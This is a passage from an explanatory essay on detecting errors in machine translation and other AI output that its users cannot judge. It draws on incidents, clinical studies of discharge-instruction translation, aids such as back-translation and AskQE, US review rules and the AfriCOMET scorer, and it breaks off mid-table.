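# Oversight of AI output that its users cannot check

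## Who cannot check an AI's output, and what can be done instead

Many people use AI output that they cannot judge. Machine translation is the clearest example. Most people open a translation app because they do not know one of the two languages, so they cannot tell whether the translation is right. Google Translate alone handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion users, as the Swedish journalist Colliander reported in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (2026). Patients who ask a chatbot about a drug, or tenants who ask one about a lease, are in much the same position. Overseeing such output means finding its errors without relying on the user's judgement.

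In July 2025 Siddaramaiah, then chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted an Instagram tribute in Kannada, the local language, to the actress B. Saroja Devi, who had just died. Meta's automatic English translation included the words "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away", Orie reported for CNN in *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister’s death*. A reader who knew no Kannada could not see that the translation named the wrong person. Meta apologised and said it had fixed the fault. The mistake came to light quickly because Siddaramaiah was alive, in office, and had a media adviser who could write to Meta. Few mistranslations are exposed this way. Orie also reported Siddaramaiah's warning that many readers might not realise they were reading an automatic translation.

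### Three kinds of user

The English readers of that post did not know the language. Such users can often read one side of a translation very well, but they have nothing to compare it with.

Novices know the language of an AI's answer but lack the skill to judge its content. This gap is separate from not knowing the language, as a legal example from Colliander shows. Ariella Baltié, who translates legal documents, reviewed an AI translation from French in which *le demandeur*, the plaintiff in a lawsuit, had become "the requester". A bilingual reader with no legal training might well miss the error, because *demander* does mean to ask for something and catching the mistake requires knowing what courts call the parties.

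A third group consists of people who read little or not at all and get their answers by voice. They may know the language perfectly and have years of practice in the subject, but they hear an answer once and have to remember it. A reader can go back over a sentence or compare the name of a drug with the name on the packet. People who can't read also miss written safeguards, such as the small notice that a text is an automatic translation. A migrant who never learned to read and asks a phone about a court summons in a foreign language may belong to all three groups.

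### Senders and recipients

Senders and recipients also face different obstacles to checking a translation. The sender knows what the original says but cannot read the translation, and the recipient can read only the translation, whether or not the original is included.

Samara Zuza, a translator with Respond Crisis Translation, told the Taipei Times (2023) about the asylum application of a Brazilian man in immigration detention in California. An AI app had translated his papers poorly, getting the city and state wrong and reversing sentences, and the form went to the court with those errors. The applicant presumably could not read English well enough to object. The court could read the English, but could not tell from the text alone that a place name was wrong.

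In conversation, people take turns as sender and receiver. The Professional Interpreter's blog post *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026) describes a traffic stop in Kansas in 2017. A state trooper used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car, but the Spanish translation was closer to asking whether he could look for the car. The driver agreed. The trooper could not read the Spanish, and the driver had no way to know what the trooper had meant to ask. A federal court later threw out the evidence because it did not accept that the driver had clearly consented. The trooper could have used the app to translate the Spanish back into English, a method called back-translation that is available to any sender, but nothing obliged him to.

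Social media platforms can translate a post automatically without involving the sender. In the same year, according to The Professional Interpreter, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with an Arabic greeting, roughly "good morning". Facebook's software translated this into Hebrew as "attack them". The man had not asked for a translation and had no occasion to check one. Israeli police arrested him and questioned him for several hours, and reportedly no Arabic-speaking officer had looked at the original post.

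Organisations also send out text, often in languages that nobody in the responsible office reads. The Japanese broadcaster NHK ran AI subtitles in several languages. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, an employee noticed that the Chinese subtitles used China's name for islands that Japan controls and China claims. NHK closed the service that day. Sahan Journal reported that a member of the Hmong community in Minnesota had to tell a state agency that its Hmong text was "missing parts of the sentences". That text is not known to have come from AI, but the agency had the same difficulty. Both organisations learned of the fault because someone who could read the language happened to look at the text.

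### Adequacy and fluency

Specialists judge a translation by its adequacy (whether it keeps the meaning of the source) and its fluency (whether it reads well). *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of each going wrong. The Spanish for "I looked at a stringed instrument in a display case" came out as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase", which is clumsy, but a reader can roughly work out what to look for. The Spanish for "I stepped on letters and signs of many languages" came out as "Write letters and signs of many languages", which reads better but sends the reader to the wrong place.

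A person who reads only the output can judge only its fluency, and is likely to take fluency as a sign of adequacy. The University of Edinburgh notes that users tend to trust machine translations that are easy to understand, even misleading ones. This habit was tolerable when most bad translations read poorly. Carol Bereuter, a medical translator whom Colliander quotes from a BBC report, thinks better AI has made the problem worse, because the text now flows naturally and the errors are much harder to find.

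Errors of meaning are also a fairly small share of all errors, which makes them easy to miss in a quick read. Colliander reports that the Open Knowledge Association, a Swiss non-profit that translates Wikipedia articles with AI, studied 119 of its articles and found that between 5 and 6 percent of the errors changed the original meaning. A proofreader who has corrected twenty awkward phrases may well have seen only one such error, or none.

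### Random and repeated errors

Suppose a leaflet gives a dose as 50 μg, and the translation changes the μ ("micro") to "milli". The patient then reads 50 milligrams, a thousand times the intended dose. Bereuter has seen this substitution in an AI text. It is unclear from her account whether the system made the error once or always makes it, which matters a great deal to anyone trying to catch it.

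If the error is random and occurs in one run in ten, two more runs of the same leaflet will very probably expose a mistake in the first translation, since the chance that both repeat it is 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a hundred. But if the system replaces micrograms with milligrams every time it translates the symbol between those two languages, all three runs will agree on 50 milligrams. The agreement will look like confirmation, and every patient whose medicine is measured in micrograms will get the same wrong dose.

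Real failures can mix random and repeated errors. *That time “AI” translation almost caused a fight* (Holwerda, 2025) describes a test in which the computer historian Michal Necasek repeatedly asked Google about the IBM PS/2 Model 280, a computer that never existed. Google's AI summary described a different machine each time, and only about one run in ten correctly said that there was no such model. The made-up details were random, so anyone who asked twice would have had reason to be suspicious. But the claim that the machine existed was close to a repeated error, and a user who accepted only what the answers had in common would still have believed it. Necasek remarked that the non-experts who would benefit most from such a summary are the most likely to be misled by it.

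Some repeated errors can be noticed only by comparing many translations, since each sentence seems fine by itself. Most users never make that comparison. For example, when a language has one pronoun for "he" and "she", a system translating into English has to pick one, and systems have tended to pick by stereotype, calling a doctor "he" and a nurse "she". Liebling, Robertson and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities for Human-centered Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, list this among the systematic errors that researchers have documented. They also describe librarians who introduce immigrants to translation apps. The librarians judge an app from repeated use, while the immigrants judge it from a single try.

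A *silent systematic failure* is an error that a system repeats under the same conditions and that its users do not notice. The conditions may be as narrow as one symbol or as broad as a whole language. Low-resource languages, which have little digital text or rated data for training and testing AI systems, are an obvious place to look for these failures. An average error rate over all languages is a poor way to find them, because if one request in 200 is in a given language and the system gets every one of those wrong, the overall rate rises by at most half a percentage point.

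### Why complaints and ratings do not reveal it

A company might reasonably expect to hear about a fault that affects thousands of people. But a complaint needs more than a fault. The number of complaints is roughly

complaints = outputs × share wrong × chance of noticing × chance of complaining once noticed

and for users who cannot judge the output, the chance of noticing may be close to zero. Some invented numbers show what follows. Take 100,000 translations, of which 5 percent are wrong. If half the people who receive a wrong one notice, and one in fifty of those complains, the company gets 50 complaints. Now let a new version halve the errors but read so smoothly that only one recipient in a hundred notices. The company should expect half a complaint, which is to say probably none. Complaints have fallen a hundredfold and errors by half. An empty inbox is compatible with nearly any error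 rate.

Ratings are worse than complaints in one respect. A user who doesn't notice an error won't complain about it, but may give the answer five stars, which is then wrongly counted as evidence that the system works.

Xiao and colleagues tested something like this with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C., who had to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. In each of four rounds, they saw a Spanish message with an English translation, rated the translation, and chose which of two pictures matched the message. The translations in the second and third rounds contained errors. Visitors with high Spanish proficiency noticed errors of every type, while those with no Spanish noticed none, not even clumsy English that native English speakers had spotted in earlier trials. When the mistranslation pointed to the wrong picture, visitors with little or no Spanish chose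 less accurately than they did with correct translations, but the researchers found no significant drop in their confidence.

At the end, the visitors rated on a five-point scale how willing they would be to use the translator again. The average was 3.00 among those who had seen harmless errors of meaning, 2.90 among those who had seen misleading ones and 2.81 among those who had seen clumsy English. The gap between 2.90 and 2.81 was not statistically significant, but both averages were significantly below 3.00. So the misleading translations did make visitors slightly less willing to use the tool again. The drop would probably be even smaller for a real system, because the experimenters told visitors after every round whether they had picked the right picture, whereas nobody tells a patient that a translated leaflet has misled them.

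The experiment was limited because only 63 of the visitors knew no Spanish and nothing was at stake in the result. But Xiao and colleagues suspect that people who volunteer for a study in a museum look at translations more carefully than most, in which case ordinary users would notice less. They also offer an explanation for over-reliance, which means accepting output that one should have rejected. In their account, the visitors who knew no Spanish had no way to assess the translations and nothing else to go on, so they relied on them without especially believing in them.

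An error can persist even when users notice it. For months, callers who chose Spanish on the phone line of Washington State's licensing department heard an AI voice speaking English in a strong Spanish accent, as Attanasio reported in *Washington roasted for using AI feature with heavily accented English* (2026). Any caller could hear that something was wrong. The department traced the problem, which was not a mistranslation, to its own staff. It fixed the voice only after Maya Edwards, whose husband had heard it the previous summer, found it still in use in February and posted a video that drew about two million views. In OPB's *Washington state couple seeks licensing help in Spanish* (2026), she said she was most surprised "that nobody checked it". Errors in fluent output are harder to notice, so they can last much longer.

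For the same reason, news stories are a poor guide to how common such failures are. Every incident above became public because somebody recognised the error and could publicise it. Siddaramaiah called translations on social media "often inaccurate", according to The Week's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* (2025). He may well be right, but one politician's experience can't establish an error rate. Someone has to look for errors deliberately to measure how common they are or to warn people before harm is done.

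### Four ways of checking

In a *sampling audit*, competent people check a sample of outputs to estimate the quality of the whole. They must know both languages for translations, or the subject for answers, and they need access to all the outputs to draw the sample. A hospital can therefore audit its translated leaflets, but a patient who has only one leaflet cannot.

In *native-speaker review*, a person fluent in the language of particular outputs reads them. Fluency is enough to catch garbled or offensive text, but the reviewer must also understand the original to confirm that a translation preserves its meaning. In *expert review*, someone who knows the field, such as a pharmacist or a lawyer, reads the outputs for novices.

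In *reference-free quality estimation*, a model scores an output using only the input and the output, without a correct answer for comparison. For a translation, this means nobody present needs to know either language. The model must already have that knowledge, usually from training on translations that people have rated, and such ratings are scarce for low-resource languages.

*Self-reported uncertainty* involves no outside checker. The model gives an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, or refuses to answer. Colliander reports that François Yvon, a research director at the French research agency CNRS, expects the real breakthrough in translation only when systems can do this. The user needs no knowledge of the language or the subject, but the estimates have to match the model's actual accuracy (calibration), and a user who does not read has to hear them.

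## Doctors and neighbours passing on translations they cannot read

A patient leaving an American emergency department usually takes home a sheet of discharge instructions that lists the diagnosis, the drugs to take and the symptoms that mean they should return. A doctor writes it in English. If the patient reads only Chinese or Somali, the doctor can machine-translate and print it within a minute, but must then decide whether to hand over a page that he or she cannot read. Someone who translates public health advice for a neighbour faces the same decision with less training.

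### How often discharge instructions go wrong

In 2019 Khoong and colleagues checked Google Translate's Spanish and Chinese versions of such sheets. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) reports that most of the sentences were accurate, but 2 percent of the Spanish ones and 8 percent of the Chinese ones risked clinically significant harm. If a sheet has twenty sentences and errors fall independently, about a third of Spanish sheets and four in five Chinese sheets would have at least one such sentence.

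Spanish and Chinese have plenty of text for training. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) asked native speakers of seven languages to assess translations of 20 common discharge phrases. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* that accuracy in that study ranged from 94 percent in Spanish to 55 percent in Armenian, with Farsi at 67.5 percent.

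*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) tested machine translation on real discharge sheets, which are messier than stock phrases. The study split 34 sheets issued by Seattle Children's Hospital into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Microsoft's Azure AI Translator and professional translators each translated the sections into four languages. Other professional translators then scored both versions without knowing which was which. They counted an error as clinically impactful if it could delay or impair care or harm the patient.

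| Language | Sections with an impactful error, AI | Sections, professional | Whole sheets with an impactful error, AI | Whole sheets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

Among the errors, "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry", and a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, became a "test tube". One translation left out the instruction for an unwell patient to take rescue medication.

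Martos and colleagues measured errors per section, which is longer than a sentence, and also counted errors that would only delay care, so the table does not show that Chinese translation got worse after 2019. It is more useful to compare the AI with the professionals in the same language. In Spanish, the AI's rate of impactful errors per section was no higher than the professionals', but in Somali it was seven times as high. A hospital that tried the tool in Spanish, liked the result and switched it on for every language would have handed almost every Somali family a faulty sheet. This would be a silent systematic failure across a whole language, because the doctors handing out the sheets would not notice it. The Somali readers might well have noticed, since the AI's Somali averaged only 2.08 out of 5 for fluency.

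The hospital had chosen a dedicated translation system partly because its informatics leaders worried that a large language model would make things up. Wu and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4 with Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate, using the versions publicly available in September 2024. Each tool translated four short discharge instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, and one professional medical translator per language scored the results. Google Translate and Copilot both had potentially harmful text in two Albanian instructions and one Portuguese one, often because of a mistranslated abbreviation. ChatGPT-4 had none, which is encouraging, but it produced only twelve translations. If one in five of its translations contained a harmful error, a sample of twelve would still have none about 7 percent of the time.

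No tool produced harmful Vietnamese in that test, whereas Martos and colleagues found impactful errors in 41 percent of the AI's Vietnamese sections. The tools, texts and scoring all differed, so a hospital cannot assume that another hospital's error rate for a language applies to its own translations. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a pilot from January 2026, reviewers judged Claude Sonnet's Spanish clinically acceptable and flagged one case, over regional vocabulary. Newer models probably make fewer errors in other languages too, but only a test with Somali readers can show how much they have improved in Somali.

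### Sixty-five doctors and twenty-eight sentences

An error rate can help a hospital choose a tool, but a doctor has to decide about a particular discharge sheet. Mehandru and colleagues tested two aids for that decision. They showed 65 doctors who knew no Chinese 28 English sentences from six real discharge sheets, each with Google Translate's Chinese version. They deliberately picked many sentences that were likely to be mistranslated. Three bilingual physicians had judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate, and had agreed on the clinical risk of each, from insignificant to life-threatening.

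For each of the 28 sentences, the doctors said whether they would give the Chinese translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They did this first without help, then again with one of two aids, which the researchers assigned at random.

Thirty doctors saw a quality label based on a numerical score from COMET-QE, a model that estimates translation quality without a reference translation. The researchers converted each score into one of three statements: the meaning is consistent with the source, the translation retains most of the meaning, or it preserves only some of the meaning and misses significant parts. The other 35 doctors saw a back-translation, which was Google Translate's own English translation of the Chinese.

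The researchers combined accuracy and confidence in one measure, *confidence-weighted accuracy* (CWA). For each doctor,

CWA = (1/S) × Σ sign(s) × c(s)/5

where S is the number of sentences, c(s) is the doctor's confidence about sentence s, and sign(s) is +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. A decision is correct if the doctor hands over an adequate translation or holds back an inadequate one. Being right with confidence 5 earns a full point, being right with confidence 2 earns 0.4, and being wrong with confidence 5 costs a full point. The measure therefore rewards doctors for knowing when they are guessing.

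The results appear to be percentages, with 100 a perfect score. Doctors who saw the quality label scored 11.2 without help and 19.6 with it, a significant gain. Doctors who saw the back-translation scored 7.9 without help and 8.6 with it, which was not a significant gain. The 11-point gap between the groups when they had their aids was significant, but about 3 of those points were there before anyone saw an aid.

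All of these scores are low. A doctor who handed over every sentence with full confidence would be right 15 times and wrong 13 times, for a CWA of (15 − 13)/28, or about 7 percent. A doctor who handed over only the sentences with the top label would be right 19 times out of 28, and at a constant confidence of 3 would score about 21 percent. The label group scored close to that, at 19.6 percent. Its members may have become better judges of translation, but they could have got much the same score by following the label at a constant confidence of 3.

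Following the label is risky because of what it missed. The bilingual physicians had rated nine translations as moderately risky or worse, and COMET-QE gave two of them its top label. Five more got the middle label, which a busy doctor could easily take as permission. Only two of the nine got the lowest. The back-translation group did much better on sentences of this kind. Mehandru and colleagues give results for six of the nine:

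| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk of the translation | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy and three seizure drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| A knee that surgeons had drained | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| The cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
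| A painkiller, with a warning not to drink or drive | Moderate | 71% | 43% |

The antibiotic sentence told the patient to take doxycycline twice a day and Keflex four times a day for a week. COMET-QE gave the translation the middle label. Nearly half of the doctors who saw that label would have given the translation to the patient, compared with about one in eighteen of those who saw the back-translation.

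### Were the doctors sharper or just warier?

The high detection rates in the table are not enough to show that back-translation improved anyone's judgement, because a doctor who distrusts every translation would catch all the bad ones but also reject all the good ones.

Some of the evidence suggests that the back-translation simply made doctors warier. That group's overall score barely moved, though it should have risen if they had become better at telling good translations from bad, unless they also lost confidence. They scored higher than doctors with the quality label on the inadequate translations but lower on the adequate ones. With 15 good sentences and 13 bad ones, doctors who became more suspicious of every translation would gain about as much on the bad ones as they lost on the good ones, which is roughly what happened.

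But the doctors refused more often when the translations were more dangerous. They correctly refused 71 to 89 percent of the moderately risky translations in the table and 91 to 97 percent of the more dangerous ones, so they seem to have reacted to what they read. Most likely, they saw real errors in the back-translations and also mistook harmless clumsiness for error. For example, one English sentence told a patient that they had lost consciousness after getting an IV placed, which the back-translation rendered as "after the vein injection". A doctor can't tell from this whether the Chinese is wrong or whether the odd phrase arose in translating it back into English.

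So back-translation mostly made the doctors more cautious, and to some extent better at spotting the bad translations. That may still be worthwhile. CWA penalises refusing a harmless sentence as heavily as approving a life-threatening one, which few hospitals would do. If approving a dangerous translation is ten times as bad as refusing a safe one, the back-translation group probably did better.

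This depends on what the patient gets when a doctor refuses to pass on a translation. Mehandru and colleagues told the doctors to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient, so the patient lost little if the doctor refused. In a department with no interpreter or translator, the patient would go home with instructions in English.

The doctors had more confidence in the quality label, although it had let more of the dangerous sentences through than back-translation had. They rated the label 2.6 out of 5 for use in their clinical work, against 1.6 for back-translation. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two because their strengths were complementary, but they did not test this.

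### How back-translation hides and invents errors

In back-translation, a user translates the text back into English from, say, Spanish, and treats any difference in meaning from the original English as a warning. Many apps can do this with one click, which may be why people use it so much.

The second English text can contain errors from both passes. The translation back into English may introduce an error that is not in the Spanish, or it may happen to repair one that is, so the user does not see it.

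Back-translation may repair an error by luck, when the system recovers the intended word from context, or systematically. On the leaflet where 50 micrograms became 50 milligrams, a system that has learned the same false pairing in both directions turns the milligrams back into micrograms. The two English texts then match, although the translated leaflet still gives the patient the wrong dose. Back-translation through the same system is therefore weakest against silent systematic failures.

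*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) argues that this is the rarer problem, because a high-quality system is unlikely to mask an error when translating back and at worst will introduce new ones, which makes the user overcautious. The doctors' behaviour fits that account. But the argument assumes a good system, and the Somali results show that a hospital may not have one. Some of its evidence also comes from human translations into which GPT-4o had inserted errors before Google Translate translated them back. An error is less likely to disappear when one system makes it and another translates it back than when the same system does both.

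Mehandru and colleagues describe an earlier study by Zouhar and colleagues in which people had to book a hotel room in a language they did not speak. Seeing a back-translation greatly increased their confidence in the message but did not improve the translations.

None of this helps the recipient, who cannot read the original. If a Spanish speaker translates the message back into English, she cannot read the result, and translating that into Spanish again only gives her a second text of unknown quality. A doctor who can check an outgoing discharge sheet this way has the same problem as the recipient when a patient's Chinese medical records arrive translated into English.

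### Turning the comparison into questions

Comparing two long paragraphs is tedious, and small differences in wording distract from large differences in meaning. AskQE breaks the comparison into questions that the sender can read. It works as follows:

1. A language model lists the separate facts in the English source. A second model discards any fact that the source contradicts, which leaves about three per sentence.
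2. A language model writes questions that the source can answer, using those facts as a guide.
3. The same model answers each question from the source. These answers serve as the reference.
4. Google Translate turns the translation back into English, and the model answers the same questions from that text.
5. The program compares each pair of answers.

A user can compare each pair of answers, one from the source and one from the back-translation. Suppose the invented instruction "Take one tablet twice per day for seven days" is back-translated as "Take one tablet every two days for seven days". The questions might be how much to take, how often, and for how long. The first and third answers match, but the second is "twice per day" in the source and "every two days" in the back-translation, so the user can see that the translation may have changed the dose.

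The program can also compute a score. If D measures the similarity of two answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and there are N questions,

AskQE score = (1/N) × Σ D(answer from source, answer from back-translation)

D could be the word overlap between the answers. "Twice per day" and "every two days" share no words, so the instruction would score (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. The list of pairs is more useful to a person than the score, because a person can't tell from 0.67 what went wrong.

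Since the method relies on a back-translation, it can miss errors that the back-translation hides. If the back-translation turns a mistaken "milligrams" back into "micrograms", both answers will be "50 micrograms" and the table will show a match. Ki and colleagues also found that AskQE had trouble with changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small". Such changes can matter in medicine, for instance when a sheet tells patients to return if they have severe pain.

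The score separated serious inserted errors from trivial ones well. Translations with a spelling mistake averaged 0.815, and those with an altered meaning averaged 0.496. The gap was much smaller on real biomedical translations in which professional translators had marked the errors. Passages with no significant error averaged 0.736, and those with a critical error averaged 0.688.

Ki and colleagues then simulated a user who uses a score to accept or reject each of the real translations. Decisions based on AskQE matched the professionals' ratings 75.75 percent of the time, against 68.85 percent for a score that directly compares the source with its back-translation and 63.77 percent for the quality estimation model xCOMET.

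AskQE was the best of the methods, but it may be only slightly better than accepting every translation. The researchers also tried a crude rule that rejected a translation only if more than five answers differed. AskQE asked an average of 3.4 questions per passage, so this rule could hardly ever reject anything, yet it still reached 74.19 percent agreement. Most of the translations were evidently acceptable, so someone who accepted nearly all of them would have looked almost as accurate as someone using the full method. When the rule allowed only one difference, agreement fell to 42 percent. Many of the differences must have been harmless changes of wording or noise from the back-translation, much like the false alarms that seem to have put off the doctors.

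### What helped people decide whether to share

The simulation involved no people, but in a second paper, *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers in the United States with little or no Spanish to imagine sharing official COVID-19 guidance with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Each saw 20 English sentences with Spanish translations and chose whether to share each translation as it stood or have a bilingual person review it first. Five bilingual annotators had rated the translations and, by majority vote, judged ten good enough to share and the other ten not.

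Participants decided once without help and then again with one of four aids. The first was error highlights, which coloured the suspect words in the Spanish text. The second was a short written explanation of the translation's quality from the language model Llama-3 70B. The third was a back-translation. The fourth was a question-and-answer table from AskQE, with matching answers in orange and differing ones in blue.

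| Aid | Decision accuracy with the aid | CWA with the aid | Right answers turned wrong | Wrong answers left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 0.647 | 0.239 | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Written explanation | 0.693 | 0.353 | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 0.716 | 0.388 | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Question-and-answer table | 0.765 | 0.488 | 7.8% | 15.3% |

The last two columns give shares of all decisions. Ki and colleagues call them over-reliance and under-reliance, meaning reliance on the aid. A participant who correctly decides to share a good translation and then changes her mind because of a misleading explanation counts as over-relying, even though she ends up trusting the translation too little.

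Every aid except the highlights significantly improved accuracy. The highlights probably failed because they marked words in Spanish, and a person who can't read a sentence gains little from learning which part of it is suspect. Participants also found them the most mentally demanding of the four aids. The question-and-answer table did significantly better than the highlights and the written explanations, but its lead over back-translation was not statistically significant. That comparison matters because the table requires several model calls while back-translation takes one click, but 73 people in four groups are too few to settle it.

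Participants rated the written explanations as helpful as the back-translations and the table, at 4.39 out of 5. But they changed right answers to wrong ones almost twice as often with the explanations as with either of the others. An explanation gives a verdict that a user who knows no Spanish cannot check. The back-translation and the table give the user English material to compare, so the user still has to do some of the judging.

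In every group except the one with written explanations, participants judged good translations significantly more accurately than bad ones. For safety, catching the bad ones matters more. The doctors did catch most of the dangerous sentences when they had a back-translation, but differences between the tasks could explain this apparent conflict. The doctors were reading about drugs and symptoms they knew well, and would have noticed a strange dose. Someone reading public guidance may not know which details matter.

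Both experiments also used a far higher share of bad translations than most users would meet in a well-supported language. Half of the Spanish sentences were unfit to share, as were 13 of the doctors' 28. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 percent of sentences are bad, and that a user rejects 70 percent of bad translations and 20 percent of good ones. In 1,000 sentences, the user catches 14 of the 20 bad ones and rejects 196 good ones. A bilingual reviewer who receives all 210 will find a real error in only one of every fifteen, and people who find so few errors tend to stop looking carefully. For a language with an error rate like that of the Somali sheets, most of the sentences rejected with the same aid would be bad, but hiring a translator would be quicker than using the tool.

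### Readers who judge by fluency

Recipients have to judge a translation by how it reads, and knowing a little of the other language does not help much. In the museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues, 353 of the 452 visitors knew some Spanish. They noticed clumsy English but missed errors of meaning, whether misleading or harmless.

Visitors who had encountered misleading errors were more likely to say that they had compared the Spanish with the English. The comparison didn't help those who lacked good Spanish, so people can learn that they need to check a translation and still be unable to do it.

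The Seattle scores suggest that fluency is an unreliable guide to adequacy in both directions. The AI's Spanish sheets were less fluent than the professionals' (3.82 against 4.20 out of 5) but about as adequate (4.61 against 4.70). A parent who judged by style would have trusted the AI's sheet less for no good reason. In Somali, the clumsy style did accompany less adequate content. Someone who reads only one language cannot tell which of these situations applies.

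### The American rule on human review

US law addresses the problem by requiring someone who can read both languages. Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes, including on the basis of national origin. Its regulations bind "covered entities", which the National Health Law Program's *Title VI and Section 1557 Language Access Requirements* (2025) defines as recipients of federal financial assistance, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and bodies set up under Title I of the Act. Most hospitals take federal money, so the regulations apply to them.

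Under 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), in the eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a machine translation "must be reviewed by a qualified human translator" if the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. A discharge sheet with drug doses seems to meet all three conditions.

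When HHS wrote the rule in 2024, it declined to require human review of every machine translation or to make hospitals tell patients that they had used one, as the lawyer Nguyen (2026) explains in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*. In a December 2024 letter, it added a narrow exception for emergencies, in which the translator may review the text afterwards, "as soon as practicable", and the provider should warn the patient that the document may contain errors. If a discharge sheet is reviewed late, the patient may have taken several doses before anyone finds a mistake.

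The rule was still in force in the summer of 2026. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations, but only where they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. According to the official notice in the Federal Register (2026), the other provisions remain in force, and HHS said in June that it would keep enforcing the protections against national-origin discrimination.

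The law surrounding the review rule has become less favourable to patients who don't read English. Language-access duties also rest on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, and KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule under which HHS will no longer use disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI. A practice has a disparate impact when it treats everyone alike but still puts one group at a disadvantage, as when a hospital gives every patient the same sheet in English. The final rule doesn't change the wording of the review rule, but it may weaken one of the ways a patient could challenge a hospital that translates nothing.

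Nobody seems to have measured how often hospitals comply with the review rule, but the indirect evidence is not encouraging. Taira and colleagues wrote in 2021 that many hospitals had no mechanism for written translation, so emergency staff used Google Translate. In the survey by Mehandru and colleagues, published before the current rule, 17 percent of the doctors said they used Google Translate monthly when writing discharge instructions, and another 14 percent said they used it more often. All of them had said they knew no Chinese, so they could not have reviewed translations into that language themselves.

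Delay is a large part of the difficulty. Martos and colleagues report that hospitals can get a professional translation within 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances but more commonly wait several days. Reviewing a machine's draft should be quicker than translating from scratch, though their study did not measure by how much. *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* (2025) describes discharge instructions as rarely translated in time, and Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8 percent of patients who preferred a language other than English received their instructions in it. At that rate, patients' language rights are probably breached more often by instructions given in English than by unreviewed translations.

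Human review would not remove every error either. The professional translations in Seattle had impactful errors in 7 to 20 percent of sections, depending on the language. The regulation sets no maximum error rate for reviewed translations and does not require hospitals to count the errors their reviewers miss. It also applies only to hospitals, so no one reviews the translation a patient gets by photographing the English sheet at home with a translation app.

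## Scoring translations into African languages without a reference

An office that machine-translates health messages into Twi, a language of Ghana, may employ nobody who reads Twi. A reference-free quality estimation model can still score each message, and the office can hold back those with low scores. Mehandru and colleagues showed doctors a quality label that worked this way for Chinese. Scoring is harder for African languages because, until recently, they had very few of the human ratings that such a model needs.

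### How a model is trained to predict ratings

Most of the trained models described here follow a design called COMET, which has two parts. The first is a multilingual encoder, a language model trained on text in many languages. It converts each sentence into a long list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings should get similar lists, whatever their language. The second, the regressor, is a small network that takes the lists for the source and the translation and outputs a single score.

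At first these scores are meaningless. Developers take translations that people have rated and adjust the model until its scores come close to the ratings. If x_i is a source sentence, y_i its translation, h_i the human rating and f_θ the model with adjustable parameters θ, they look for the θ that minimises the mean squared error over N rated translations:

L(θ) = (1/N) × Σ (f_θ(x_i, y_i) − h_i)²

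Every rated sentence has equal weight in this sum, so a wrong drug dose counts no more in training than a wrong adjective that received the same rating.

Some raters are stricter than others, so researchers usually convert each rating into a distance from that rater's own average, then rescale the results to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.65 therefore doesn't mean that 65 percent of the meaning survived or that the translation has a 65 percent chance of being right.

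A newer method skips this training and prompts a general language model for a score, as *Omnilingual MT* (2026) notes.

Many African languages lacked both the text needed to train a scorer's encoder and the ratings needed to train its regressor.

### AfriCOMET and its thirteen tests

*AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* (Wang, Adelani and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first reference-free scorer for African languages. The researchers sampled 520 Wikipedia sentences for each of 13 translation directions. At least two bilingual native speakers with university degrees rated each translation. The raters marked additions, omissions, mistranslations and untranslated words, then scored adequacy from 0 to 100. The researchers discarded translations whose scores differed by more than 34 points. They had planned to cover more languages but could not find enough raters.

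They used these ratings only to tune and test the scorer, AfriCOMET. The training ratings came from well-resourced languages, none of them indigenous to Africa. They hoped that an encoder adapted to 17 African languages would let the scorer apply its training to those languages.

The researchers used Spearman correlation to measure how closely the scorer's ranking of the translations matched the raters' ranking. It is 1 if the two rankings are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the results for translation from English into nine sub-Saharan languages, beside those of CometKiwi, an earlier scorer whose encoder had not been adapted in this way.

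| Language | CometKiwi | AfriCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.756 | 0.718 |
| Hausa | 0.245 | 0.586 |
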